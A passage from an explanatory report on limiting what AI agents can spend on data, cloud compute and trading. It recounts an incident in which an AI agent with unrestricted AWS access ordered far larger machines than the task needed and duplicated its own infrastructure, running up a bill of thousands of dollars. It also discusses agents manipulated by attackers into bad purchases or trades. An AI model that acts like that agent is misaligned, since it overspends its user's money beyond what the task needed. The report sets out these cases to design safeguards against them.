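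The larger figure was probably months old. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* discusses a Bloomberg report of $24 million in 30 days, a figure that came from the protocol's own website. MEXC's *a16z and Artemis question hype around AI agent payments* (2026) dates that report to March 7. Payments could have reached $24 million again in July, but this is unlikely because Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) found a total of $52.7 million from May 2025 to September 2026, and one month at $24 million would be almost half of that. The website's figure looked doubtful even in March, because Levine found only about $3 million on the blockchain for the same 30 days, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter.

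Artemis removes wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money in circles. It doesn't publish the full rules, because people could use them to avoid detection. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the filter removed an average of 64% of payments between November 2025 and February 2026. Removing 64% of 75.41 million leaves about 27 million, which is still nine times 2.89 million. The rest of the gap most likely comes from the different months and ways of counting.

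The adjusted figures have problems too. Visa, also using Artemis data, counts 109.6 million adjusted payments by April 2026. But the busiest month in CryptoSlate's account had 4.85 million, and twelve months at that rate would total only 58 million. Artemis has changed its filter over time, which may explain the difference.

Ling and colleagues, who explain their method in full, examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. To detect fake traffic, they traced whether money ever left a group of linked wallets. Automated timing and identical prices can't expose it, because real agents also pay automatically, often at a fixed price. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a completely closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a linked group. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of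 the money back to the wallet that had funded them.

The remaining 15% is about 2.2 million payments a month. Bitquery also counted about 2.2 million for August, after removing two repetitive loops from small payments on several blockchains. These figures and Artemis's 2.89 million cover different months and blockchains, so their agreement is partly luck, but two to three million a month is a reasonable estimate of the payments that aren't obviously circular.

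Much of that traffic may still have nothing to do with AI, because a scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge removed suspicious flows, which left $25.6 million, and then looked for small, varied payments. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of the money looked like agents' spending. That test may miss an agent that buys the same thing from one seller every day, as the forecasting agent does with freight prices.

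The number of active sellers matters more to the firm than the total number listed. Ling and colleagues checked the 910 websites behind the catalogue's listings on Base and found that only 52% still returned a payment request. Bitquery found that just 4.6% of sellers with fewer than ten payments in July received any in August, compared with 97% of those with at least 1,000. A short list of established sellers therefore excludes far fewer useful services than the size of the catalogue suggests.

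### Judging data before buying it

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a basic difficulty with selling information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. This problem, known as Arrow's information paradox, applies to the agent's $12 price history just as it does to an invention.

Sellers can reduce this problem by providing descriptions and samples. Suppose three in ten files from new sellers are useless, and checking a 50-cent sample identifies four in five of the useless ones. Checking a sample first then saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the file's price, so it pays for itself on files above about $2.08. On a $15 file, the average saving is $3.60 before subtracting the price of the sample. The agent should choose which rows to sample, because a seller would show its best ones.

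An AI agent can also inspect a whole document and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated market where buyers' agents could read information before deciding whether to pay, and kept only what they bought. Inspecting the information first led to better answers. In a real market, a seller would need some assurance that the buyer's agent deletes what it doesn't buy. Running the agent on a computer that the buyer doesn't control might provide this.

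### What a licence allows

Data companies usually sell a licence, which is permission to use the data in certain ways, and keep ownership of the data. A licence may allow internal research but forbid using the data in products for clients or to train AI models. It may require the buyer to delete the file after 30 days. It may also forbid resale, which sometimes includes publishing a chart from which a reader could recover the figures. If the data describes people in the EU, the buyer also needs its own lawful basis for using it under EU data protection law, and paying for the file doesn't provide one.

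The agent can easily break such terms while trying to save money. If it stores each freight price to avoid paying for it twice, it may breach a rule against keeping copies. The x402 reply described by Cloudflare includes the amount to pay and where to send it, but not a licence. The payment confirmation therefore shows that the firm paid for the data, but not how it may use the data.

Cloudflare also uses code 402 to charge for web pages. It opened its pay per crawl service for private testing in July 2025, and its documentation now lists the service as Cloudflare's alternative to x402. A website owner sets a price per request for AI crawlers, which are programs that read pages in bulk. A crawler can include a maximum price in its first request and receive the page immediately if the owner's price is no higher. Cloudflare collects the money and pays the owner. The crawler's maximum applies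 to a single page, so reading 40,000 pages at one cent each would still cost $400.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that reached version 1.0 in December 2025, lets a website owner publish terms of use in a file that software can read. The owner can, for example, allow search engines to index a page but forbid AI training, or ask for a fee each time an AI system uses the page. These categories are too broad to settle whether the forecasting firm may show a client a particular chart. RSL can't stop a crawler that ignores the file, so the owner has to use a service that blocks such crawlers or rely on the courts.

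Sellers often list larger datasets on exchanges such as AWS Data Exchange and Snowflake Marketplace, where each offer includes a price and a contract. Sellers on Snowflake can provide a limited trial before purchase. Sellers on AWS can ask buyers to describe their intended use, then approve or reject them. The agent could write that description in seconds, but a person should write it because the firm would be responsible for a false answer.

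### Stopping an expensive query before it runs

Some data is free to use but costs money to search. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, hosts public datasets, including GDELT, a large archive of events in the news. Under its standard pricing, Google charges for the amount of data a query reads. The US rate has been $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) since 2023. A query that reads eight tebibytes costs $50, even if the answer is a single number.

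A setting called "maximum bytes billed" can prevent this. BigQuery estimates how much data a query will read before running it. If the estimate is above the maximum, the query fails and costs nothing. The firm's $15 limit per purchase corresponds to 15 / 6.25 = 2.4 tebibytes. For some tables the estimate is higher than the amount Google would bill, so the setting occasionally blocks a query that the firm could have afforded. Athena, a similar service from Amazon, can cancel a query that passes a limit, but the customer still pays for the data the query has already read.

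The maximum applies to each query separately, so the firm's ledger still has to reserve $15 for each one. The firm's own code should also submit the queries, because an agent that writes the settings can leave out the maximum.

### Clean rooms and privacy budgets

A data owner may want to limit what a buyer learns, however much the buyer is willing to pay. In a data clean room, outsiders can run permitted calculations on the owner's data but can't copy it. For example, a retailer could let the forecasting firm see average spending by region but block any result based on fewer than 100 customers.

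Even with a minimum group size, the firm can learn what one person spent by asking for the total spending of 1,000 customers, asking for the total again without that person, and subtracting. Differential privacy protects against this by adding random noise to every answer. Adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection.

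When someone asks several questions, the values of ε add up:

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

The data owner can set a maximum for this total, called a privacy budget. If the budget is 1 and the firm uses ε = 0.1 for each count of customers, it can ask for ten counts. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so each count will be off by about 10. That hardly matters for a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. Using ε = 0.5 would reduce the average error to 2, but the firm could ask for only two counts.

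AWS Clean Rooms supports both minimum group sizes and privacy budgets. Like a money budget, a privacy budget needs a reliable running total, but the data owner can't restore the part used by a mistaken question, because the firm has already learned the answer.

### Spending $300 on three sources

In February 2027, the firm adds Google to its approved sellers and has the agent use three sources. By the end of the month, the agent has bought the following:

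| Source | Purchases | Cost | Limit that applies before the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight Index, through x402 | 1,800 prices at $0.05 | $90 | One $5 session a day |
| Harbor Data | 28 port tables at $4 | $112 | $15 per purchase |
| News archive in BigQuery | 12 billed tebibytes at $6.25 | $75 | 2.4 tebibytes per query |

That comes to $277 and leaves $23. The agent then finds a shipping history from Tidewater Records, another approved seller. Tidewater charges $12 to use the file for non-commercial research and $90 to use the same file commercially. The agent buys the $12 licence. The price is under $15, the total rises to $289, and the payment settles normally. But the firm sells its forecasts to clients, so using the file for those forecasts breaks the licence.

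The spending limit made this mistake more likely because it blocked the version the firm needed and allowed the one it couldn't use. A model might notice the word "non-commercial", but the firm shouldn't depend on that. The firm's code already refuses to sign an offer unless a person has approved the exact terms, which would have stopped the purchase if Tidewater had included its terms in the offer. With x402, where the terms may be on a separate page, a person can approve specific download addresses instead. The code would then refuse to pay for the $12 download, and the agent would have to ask a person to approve the $90 one.

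The firm's obligations can also continue after the purchase. If the $90 licence requires deletion after a year, the firm has to store the deletion date with the file and have its software delete every copy on time. A payment limit can't enforce this, because the agent can keep using an old file without spending anything.

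## Buying cloud compute

The total price of compute is rarely known in advance, because cloud providers charge for machines by the hour or second and for AI models by the amount of text they process. The forecasting firm has $1,200 a month for both. Its agent can either open an account with a new provider or work inside an existing cloud account of the firm's.

### Opening an account with a new provider

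In May 2026, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure still needed a person to create an account, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*. A service called Stripe Projects lets an agent do this itself with dozens of other providers. Cloudflare (2026), which designed the protocol with Stripe, describes three parts:

1. **Catalogue.** The agent runs a command that returns the available services in a format software can read.
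2. **Identity.** The firm has already signed in to Stripe, which confirms the firm's identity to the provider. If the firm has no account there, the provider creates one and returns credentials that the agent can use. If it has one, a person grants the agent access.
3. **Payment.** Stripe gives the provider a payment token to charge, so neither the agent nor the provider handles the card number.

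A person still has to sign in to Stripe and add a payment method. They also have to accept each provider's terms, unless the option in Stripe's command-line tool that accepts them automatically is used. A firm that wants someone to read the terms has to block that option.

The agent can also buy the wrong thing while staying within its spending limit. InfoQ quotes a viewer of the companies' demonstration who noticed that the agent bought the web address superseal.cc when the prompt asked for superseal.club.

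### Why $100 per provider isn't a total

Cloudflare says each provider can charge up to $100 a month by default, while Kernel, a provider of cloud browsers, says the default is usually $50. Each provider has its own limit. According to Render, another provider, Stripe creates a separate token for each company, and each company bills against its own.

Stripe Projects had 49 providers when Banna announced custom limits for each one in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Stripe's documentation now lists 66, so the default monthly limit of $100 per provider allows $6,600 a month in total, more than five times the firm's compute budget. An agent doing its job would be unlikely to use all 66 providers, but a manipulated agent might.

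Stripe recommends setting provider limits that add up to the total budget. Any provider without its own limit still gets the default, so the firm has to lower the default too. The firm could allow $600 at one provider and $400 at another, and set the default to $3 if Stripe accepts a figure that low. The other 64 providers could then charge up to $192 in total, which raises the maximum spend to $1,192. Each new provider in the catalogue would add $3.

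The command-line tool the agent uses can also change these limits, with a one-line command given in Stripe's *projects billing*. The firm should check that the agent's login can't run that command.

The limits apply only to charges, so they may not stop the agent from using a service. If a provider bills at the end of the month, the agent could use $400 of computing under a $100 limit. The charge would fail, but the firm might still owe the money. An "up to" payment avoids this problem for a single request because the seller knows the maximum before it starts work.

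The catalogue is mostly hosting, databases and other tools for building software, and it doesn't include AWS or Google Cloud. For large simulations, the firm will probably want the agent to work inside its existing cloud account, where the firm can set many more kinds of limit.

### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked the network's administrators for help joining. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network, that its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, and that its AWS key would expire the following week. The administrators told it to read the registration guide.

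The user had given the agent unrestricted access to an AWS account. To scan the DN42 network, the agent ordered five machines with 48 processors each, along with load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. It aimed to scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare, although most computers on DN42 are small rented servers. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent then repeatedly applied its set-up template, duplicating the whole system.

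The user noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

Machines of that type have cost a little over $2 an hour each in the US, so the five would come to about $260 for the day. The rest of the bill must have come from the duplicates, the other services and network traffic. Sending a steady 20 gigabits per second to the internet costs about $800 an hour at nine cents a gigabyte, a typical AWS price. According to Lan Tian, DN42 members also misled the agent and tried to waste its outgoing traffic.

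The agent stayed within its permissions, so the cost depended entirely on its judgement. The user concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", and a better model might well have ordered a smaller machine. But a limit of one small machine would have kept machine costs low whichever model the user chose.

### The $14,000 Bedrock bill

InfoQ describes a second incident, which was caused by stolen access keys rather than a bad decision by an agent. Attackers took the keys from a machine at a three-person agency and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. The agency usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, but its bill reached $14,000 in a day.

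The agency had built a chatbot that used Haiku, a cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave access to every model on Bedrock, and AWS had removed the setting that required customers to enable each model before using it.

Temporary credentials would have made the stolen keys useless within hours. They would not have helped much in the DN42 case, because the agent was using its own key as its user intended. A cap on account usage would have limited both bills. Both customers learned about the spending from a card charge.

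### How far spending can run past a limit

AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours late, and its budgets rely on that data. Suppose spending passes the firm's limit at noon. The budget system finds out d hours later and takes another a hours to stop the agent. If the agent can't spend faster than r dollars an hour, then

overshoot ≤ r × (d + a).

Any charges that continue after the stop, such as storage or requests already in progress, come on top.

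The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average over its day. If the forecasting agent spent at that rate, a budget with a 24-hour delay and one hour to shut everything down could overshoot its $1,200 limit by 272 × 25 = $6,800, for a total of $8,000. Setting the trigger lower wouldn't help, because it would have to be $6,800 below the limit, which is below zero.

The firm can reduce the delay or the rate of spending. The table compares the DN42 rate with $7.20 an hour, the approximate price of ten 16-processor machines. The middle rows use the delays in Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, which describes budgets for agents on that company's data platform.

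| Time until spending stops | Overshoot at $272 an hour | Overshoot at $7.20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours (late billing data, then one hour to act) | $6,800 | $180 |
| 8 hours (Snowflake's standard budget) | $2,176 | $58 |
| 2 hours (Snowflake's faster budget) | $544 | $14 |
| 5 minutes | $23 | $0.60 |

A limit on quantity keeps r low. If the firm allows ten machines, the provider can refuse the eleventh immediately, without knowing what the first ten have cost. Even a budget that reacts slowly is then useful, because the firm can set it $180 below the real limit.

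### Controls that act before the agent uses anything

The provider checks permissions on every command. The firm can give the agent credentials that expire after an hour and only let it start machines in one region and call one AI model. A forbidden command fails and costs nothing. But permission to start a machine doesn't limit how many the agent starts or how long they run.

An agent that sets up its own systems may also need the power to change permissions. An organisation policy, which AWS calls a service control policy, overrides the permissions inside an account, so an agent confined to that account can't remove it. InfoQ recommends giving each agent a separate account and using a policy to block large machines and unused models. With such a policy, AWS would have refused the DN42 agent's order for five 48-processor machines, but the agent could still have ordered many small ones.

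Service quotas limit how much an account can use at once, such as how many processors it can run. They usually apply to each region separately, so the firm also needs a policy that blocks other regions. Providers created quotas mainly to manage their own capacity. AWS may raise some automatically as a customer's use grows, so the firm should check them regularly.

Customers can set their own rate limits on requests that pass through AWS's AgentCore gateway. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) explains that the gateway checks these limits before AWS's quotas. A rule that covers several services by a shared name pattern gives each service its own allowance, so it doesn't limit their combined total.

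Prepaid credit limits the bill more directly. New AWS customers can get up to $200 in credit on a free plan, and AWS suspends the account when the credit runs out. Upgrading to a paid plan ends this protection, and the customer can't switch back. InfoQ (2025) quotes a user who recommends restricting the permission to upgrade, which is sensible when an agent uses the account. The credit wouldn't cover the firm's $1,200 budget, but the firm could use the free plan for a trial if it has never had an AWS account.

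For model calls, a gateway can enforce a budget in dollars. Cloudflare (2026) added this feature to its AI Gateway in June. The gateway calculates the cost of each request from the model's price, keeps a running total and by default blocks further requests at the limit. AWS introduced Bedrock Gateway at its conference in December. Its budgets apply "before a request ever gets to the model", according to AWS's chief executive, quoted in Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. Administrators can set separate limits for users and groups, according to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*. These budgets don't cover rented machines, and they work only if the agent has no other route to the models.

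AWS already has a similar limit for quantum computers. According to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025), the service rejects a task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget. This is easier for quantum tasks because AWS can calculate their price from the request, whereas the total price of running an ordinary machine isn't known until someone decides when to stop it.

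### Controls that act afterwards

Besides sending emails, AWS Budgets can apply a policy that blocks new machines, or stop certain running ones, when reported spending reaches a threshold. But it can't act until the spending is reported. An AWS user quoted by InfoQ points out that a thief with stolen keys could spend the whole $14,000 before the policy took effect.

Anomaly alerts compare spending with the account's usual pattern. They can catch a $200 day in an account that normally spends $10 a day, long before the account reaches a monthly limit. They don't stop the spending unless a person or program responds. AWS (2026) didn't extend its alerts to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude, until August 19.

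Alerts on events are faster than alerts on cost. When an agent starts a machine, AWS records the command within minutes, but the charge may not appear until the next day. The firm can, for example, have a program watch for any machine with more than 16 processors and shut it down.

AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* shows that faster monitoring can be inexpensive. One version of its system reads billing data, acts about an hour late and costs $3.50 a month to run, though an hour seems optimistic if the billing data is itself late. The other version reads the log of model calls, acts almost immediately and costs $15.50 a month. The extra $12 is much less than a fast agent could spend in that hour.

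### Spending caps from Google, AWS and OpenAI

For years, cloud providers offered budgets that only warned customers. Google began testing Spend Caps privately in April 2026 (McMullin and Gupta, 2026, *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*) and opened them as a public preview on July 28. According to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026), caps on AI services act within minutes because they use early cost estimates.

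Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, Google's platform for building agents, and two services that run customers' code on demand. Compute Engine, which rents out ordinary virtual machines, isn't among them. Each cap covers one service in one project, so the firm has to divide its budget again. A cap blocks new use, but requests in progress still finish, and resources such as storage continue to incur charges. The customer pays for any spending above the cap.

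The firm also has to control who can change a cap. If someone lifts a cap after it has taken effect, it won't take effect again that month unless they raise the amount. Moving the project to another billing account also lifts the cap. The agent should not have permission to change caps or move the project to another billing account.

AWS's new spend limit covers a whole project, including its machines, and only project owners can change it. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay in a month before tax, and refers to "usage that was not charged" when a customer restarts a paused project. This suggests that AWS doesn't charge for usage beyond the limit, which would make the limit much stronger than Google's.

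Few customers can use AWS's new sign-up so far. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that AWS is introducing it gradually and only for new customers. Their accounts let a coding agent set the permissions between services, so a person should check what the agent has allowed. A firm can't add its own organisation policies until it turns on AWS's advanced features.

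AWS offers optional controls that act earlier. About seven days before it expects a project to reach its limit, it can block new resources. Five days before, it can pause idle resources, and four days before, the most expensive ones. At the DN42 rate, an agent would use up $1,200 in under four and a half hours, so a forecast measured in days may come too late. "Pausing" an expensive machine deletes it after saving its disks, so a simulation would lose any work it hadn't saved to disk. If the project reaches its limit and the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS deletes the data.

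OpenAI has hard monthly limits for its own models. Requests over the limit return an error, although a little extra use can get through before the limit takes effect.

Azure has processor quotas, policies that restrict machine sizes, and budgets that send alerts or run a customer's script. Its built-in spending limit applies only to subscriptions that come with credit, and the customer can't choose the amount. A firm that pays by use therefore has to build its own cap from the other controls.

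### Holding the agent to $1,200

The firm can limit how many machines run and for how long. To do this, it can give permission to start machines to a small program outside the agent's control, called a launcher here, instead of to the agent. Suppose the agent asks for ten machines for six hours, and each machine costs $0.72 an hour. The launcher reserves 10 × 6 × $0.72 = $43.20 in the firm's ledger, starts the machines, and deletes them after six hours. A timer on the machines would be less safe, because the agent might be able to turn it off.

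The $0.72 price assumes 16 processors at 4.5 cents an hour each, close to what AWS has charged in the US for the type of machine in the DN42 case. For model calls, the firm could use Amazon's new Ergo model. Goldstuck gives its price as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The traffic and disk prices below are also typical US rates, and the firm should check all these prices against the current price list.

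| Item | Limit on quantity | Price | Most it can cost in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 694 machine-hours, at most ten machines at once | $0.72 an hour | $500 |
| Model calls | 8 million input and 1.6 million output tokens a day | $1 and $3 per million | $397 |
| Outgoing data | 700 gigabytes | $0.09 per gigabyte | $63 |
| Disk space | 400 gigabytes | $0.08 per gigabyte a month | $32 |
| Reserve in case the launcher fails | Ten machines for 25 hours | $0.72 an hour | $180 |

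The total is $1,172. The launcher counts machine-hours, a gateway counts tokens, and a proxy server, which all outgoing traffic must pass through, counts gigabytes. A quota of 160 processors stops the agent from running more than ten machines at once, even if the launcher has a bug. An organisation policy restricts the agent to this type of machine in one region, because other types can cost far more per processor.

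The quota alone wouldn't keep spending under the limit, because ten machines left on for the whole month would cost $5,357. The firm needs its slow billing budget as a backup in case the launcher fails to delete them. It can set the budget to stop all machines at $1,020, which is $180 below the limit and slightly above the $992 the agent can spend when everything works.

The token limit also depends on which model the agent uses. FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026) lists prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol on Bedrock. At those prices, the same number of tokens would cost $64 a day, or $1,984 a month, instead of $12.80 a day. The firm therefore has to restrict the agent to Ergo or set a separate token limit for each model. AWS guaranteed the GPT-5.6 Sol price only until November 21, so the gateway should also check for price changes.

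These limits would interfere with some legitimate work. A $600 simulation needs 833 machine-hours, more than the monthly allowance. Whoever approves it would have to suspend all other machine use and cut the money for model calls to about $325. The firm can also release the machine-hours weekly, so an attacker can't use the whole month's allowance in the first three days.

Limits on quantity don't protect the firm from billing errors. PPC Land reports that in August 2025 Google charged developers for image tokens that its Gemini 2.5 Flash model had never generated. A dollar cap can limit the damage from such an error, and the firm's own token count would help it dispute the charge.

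### What existing controls lack

A firm that wanted to give an AI agent $1,200 to spend on compute, without building anything, would need the controls in the first column, each of which has a partial equivalent.

| Control needed | Nearest existing one | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One total across several providers | Stripe Projects' limits | A shared total, since each provider has a separate limit |
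| A cap in dollars that stops every kind of resource | AWS's project spend limit | Availability to existing customers |
| A cap on machines that acts within minutes | Google's Spend Caps | Coverage of ordinary virtual machines, and one budget for several services |
| A check on the money left before each model call | Bedrock Gateway or Cloudflare's AI Gateway | Coverage of machines, storage and traffic |
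| A check on the full price before a job starts | Amazon Braket's spending limits | Coverage of anything except quantum processors |
| A fixed limit on machines running at once | Service quotas | One limit across regions, and a guarantee that the provider won't raise it |
| A ban on expensive machines | Organisation policies | Any limit on how many cheap machines the agent starts |
| A monthly allowance of machine-hours | The firm's own launcher | Enforcement by the cloud provider if the launcher fails |

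## Trading and committing capital

When the agent buys a port table for $4, the most it can lose is $4. With a trade, the possible loss often differs from what the agent pays, and some trades even bring in cash on the day the firm takes on the risk. A ledger like the one that holds data spending to $300 would therefore track payments in the brokerage account when it should track possible losses.

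### Why a spending cap doesn't bound a trading loss

Suppose the agent expects a shipping company's shares to fall. It can sell them short, which means borrowing $500 of shares, selling them and planning to buy them back later for less. If the price triples instead, buying them back costs $1,500 and the firm loses $1,000, twice what it put in the account. In general, the loss on a short position worth V at the start is

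loss = V × (m − 1),

where m is the price at the end divided by the price at the start. There is no upper limit on m. A cap on money spent wouldn't block the trade, because a short sale brings cash in.

Borrowed money has a similar effect. If the agent buys $5,000 of shares with $500 of its own money and borrows the rest from the broker, a 10% fall uses up the $500. If the price opens 15% lower one morning, the firm has lost $750 and owes the broker $250.

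Options can create commitments much larger than their price. For $30, the agent might buy the right to purchase 100 shares at $50 each before a certain date. If the share price is at least one cent above $50 when the option expires, the US clearing house normally exercises it, and the account must then pay $5,000 for the shares. Brokers usually sell such options beforehand if the customer can't afford the shares, but a $30 spending limit doesn't ensure that they will.

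An agent that never borrows can still lose money by trading too often. Robinhood charges no commission on shares. According to The Information, it earns money from the trading firms that receive its customers' orders, and those firms aim to profit partly from the spread, the gap between the prices at which a customer can buy and sell. If the spread costs the agent 0.05% of each trade, twenty $500 trades a day cost 20 × $500 × 0.0005 = $5, or 1% of a $500 account. If the trades shrink along with the account, the agent loses about 19% of its money in a month of 21 trading days, even if market prices don't change.

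A spending cap also works badly for trading, because an agent can reuse the same money. If it makes ten purchases in a day with the same $500, its spending totals $5,000. A cap of $500 a month would stop it after one purchase, and a cap high enough for ordinary trading would hardly limit how much it can lose.

### Limits on orders and positions

Professional traders limit exposure instead. Gross exposure is the sum of all positions, ignoring whether each one gains from a rise or a fall:

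G = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|,

where x is the market value of a position, with a minus sign for a short one. Net exposure keeps the minus signs. An agent with $400 of shares in one shipping company and a $400 short position in another has a net exposure of zero, but it can lose money on both at once, and its gross exposure is $800.

| Limit | An order passes if | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
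| Cash only | The account can pay in full, and the agent sells only what it owns | The shares fall |
| Permitted instruments | The share or fund is on a list | A share on the list falls |
| Order size | The order's value is at most a set amount | Many orders build one large position |
| Price band | The order's price is within a set percentage of the latest market price | The market price is itself distorted |
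| Gross exposure | Current positions, open orders and this order together stay under a maximum | Everything falls at the same time |
| Daily loss | The account has lost less than a set amount since the previous close | The price jumps before anyone can act |
| Order rate | The agent has placed fewer than a set number of orders in the period | A few large orders do the damage |

The cash-only restriction is the most useful of these. It rules out short selling and loans, so the agent can't lose more than the account contains. It also slows trading, because US share trades settle on the next business day and the agent can't use the proceeds of a sale in a strict cash account until then. Each dollar can buy shares only once a day, so the twenty daily trades become one purchase and one sale, and the cost falls from $5 to $0.50. Some brokers advance the proceeds immediately, which removes this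 limit on trading.

Some funds borrow money so that their price moves by two or three times an index's daily change. An agent can buy these funds without borrowing, so the firm has to keep them off the list of permitted instruments.

The price band and the list of permitted shares together protect the firm from a kind of theft that a payee list can't stop. An attacker who steers the agent may be unable to withdraw money from the account, but can take it through a trade. They buy a rarely traded share at $1, offer it at $5 and get the agent to buy it. The price band blocks the agent's order if the last trade was at $1. The attacker could get around the band by first trading with an accomplice at $5, so the list should contain only heavily traded shares, whose prices cost a lot to move.

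A daily loss limit is weaker because it acts only after the loss. If a share closes at $10 and opens the next morning at $6, its owner loses 40% whatever the limit is. An automatic order to sell at $9 doesn't help, since it sells at the next available price, $6. The firm can reduce such a loss only by holding less of each share, so that a $100 holding, for example, loses $40.

### What Robinhood offers

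On May 27, Robinhood (2026) opened a separate trading account to customers' own agents, which can use only the money the customer deposits there. Customers get a notification of every trade, can follow the agent's activity and profits in the app, and can disconnect it with one tap. At launch, agents could trade only shares, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* specified "long" orders, which excludes short selling. An agent therefore couldn't lose more than the deposit, as long as the customer didn't borrow.

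Robinhood's credit card for agents launched on the same day. The agent uses a virtual card and can't see the customer's main card number. Only the customer can change the spending limit, and deleting the virtual card ends the agent's access. From the start, customers could require approval of every card purchase, but for trades Robinhood promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate".

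According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent with a trading account can see the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, although it can trade in only one. Robinhood also warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

The range of permitted trades has grown quickly. Agents could trade options by July. Finder, a comparison site that earns referral fees from some providers, reported in November that they could also trade crypto, but not futures, event contracts or options orders with several parts. They can't transfer or lend crypto. A customer who chose the product in May because it allowed only shares would have lost that protection within two months unless they had their own list of permitted trades. Robinhood had still not given every customer with an outside agent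 a way to approve each trade.

In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, which by default need approval for each trade. Roberts reports that customers can also limit how much the agents trade at a time. Roberts said the agents were reaching all customers that week, but Robinhood's announcement said they were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. They were available in the app by the company's October 27 earnings call, according to the Chinese translation published by 金融界 (*Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026).

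By early July, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. A Robinhood executive told The Information that people were mostly experimenting. Some used the accounts more for research than for trading, and others set several agents against each other. The number of accounts passed 150,000 in September, and Finder later reported about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion traded. Robinhood's chief executive said on the October call that the accounts held over $250 million, which works out to roughly $1,250 each.

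The agents had thus traded more than six times what the accounts held in October, and customers had deposited much of that money only recently. That suggests fairly frequent trading, though the $1.6 billion may include the full value of the shares behind each option. Another widely repeated figure, nearly 30 million a day, is the number of times agents used Robinhood's tools, according to the company's announcement. That is about 200 uses a day for each account, and looking up a share price counts as one. Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" that often, which would imply far more trading than the dollar total does.

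For a $500 account, data subscriptions and model fees can easily cost more than the trades. Robinhood sells data subscriptions for its in-app agents at $5 to $30 a month after a free month. A $10 subscription would take 2% of the account every month, or 24% a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model is free for these agents until the end of 2026, after which customers pay for the text it processes.

Webull also lets customers connect outside agents, and it offers more products than Robinhood, including futures and event contracts. SoFi keeps its AI inside its own app, where its Composer tool carries out strategies the customer has reviewed. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as also accepting outside agents, but Finder groups Public with SoFi as keeping its AI in its own app. The forecasting firm has a more basic problem at Robinhood, where agent accounts belong to individuals. Either the owner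 opens one personally and bears the losses, or the firm finds a broker that accepts orders from software and opens company accounts with as little as $500.

### Controls from professional trading

Regulators dealt with fast, unattended trading long before language models. Some US brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with market access to check every order before it reaches the market. A broker's system must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, as well as orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch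 them off to trade faster.

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, broke the rule at enormous cost on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server started a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to split large orders into small ones and stop when they were complete, but it could no longer detect that they were complete, so it kept sending orders. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which started the old function there too.

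In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short. Its net exposure was only about $350 million, but its gross exposure was $6.65 billion. By the time it had closed these positions, Knight had lost more than $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on gross positions in the account that collected these trades, but it hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Automated emails mentioning the error also went to staff before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The forecasting firm would repeat this mistake on a small scale if it wrote an exposure limit in the agent's instructions and relied on notifications to enforce it.

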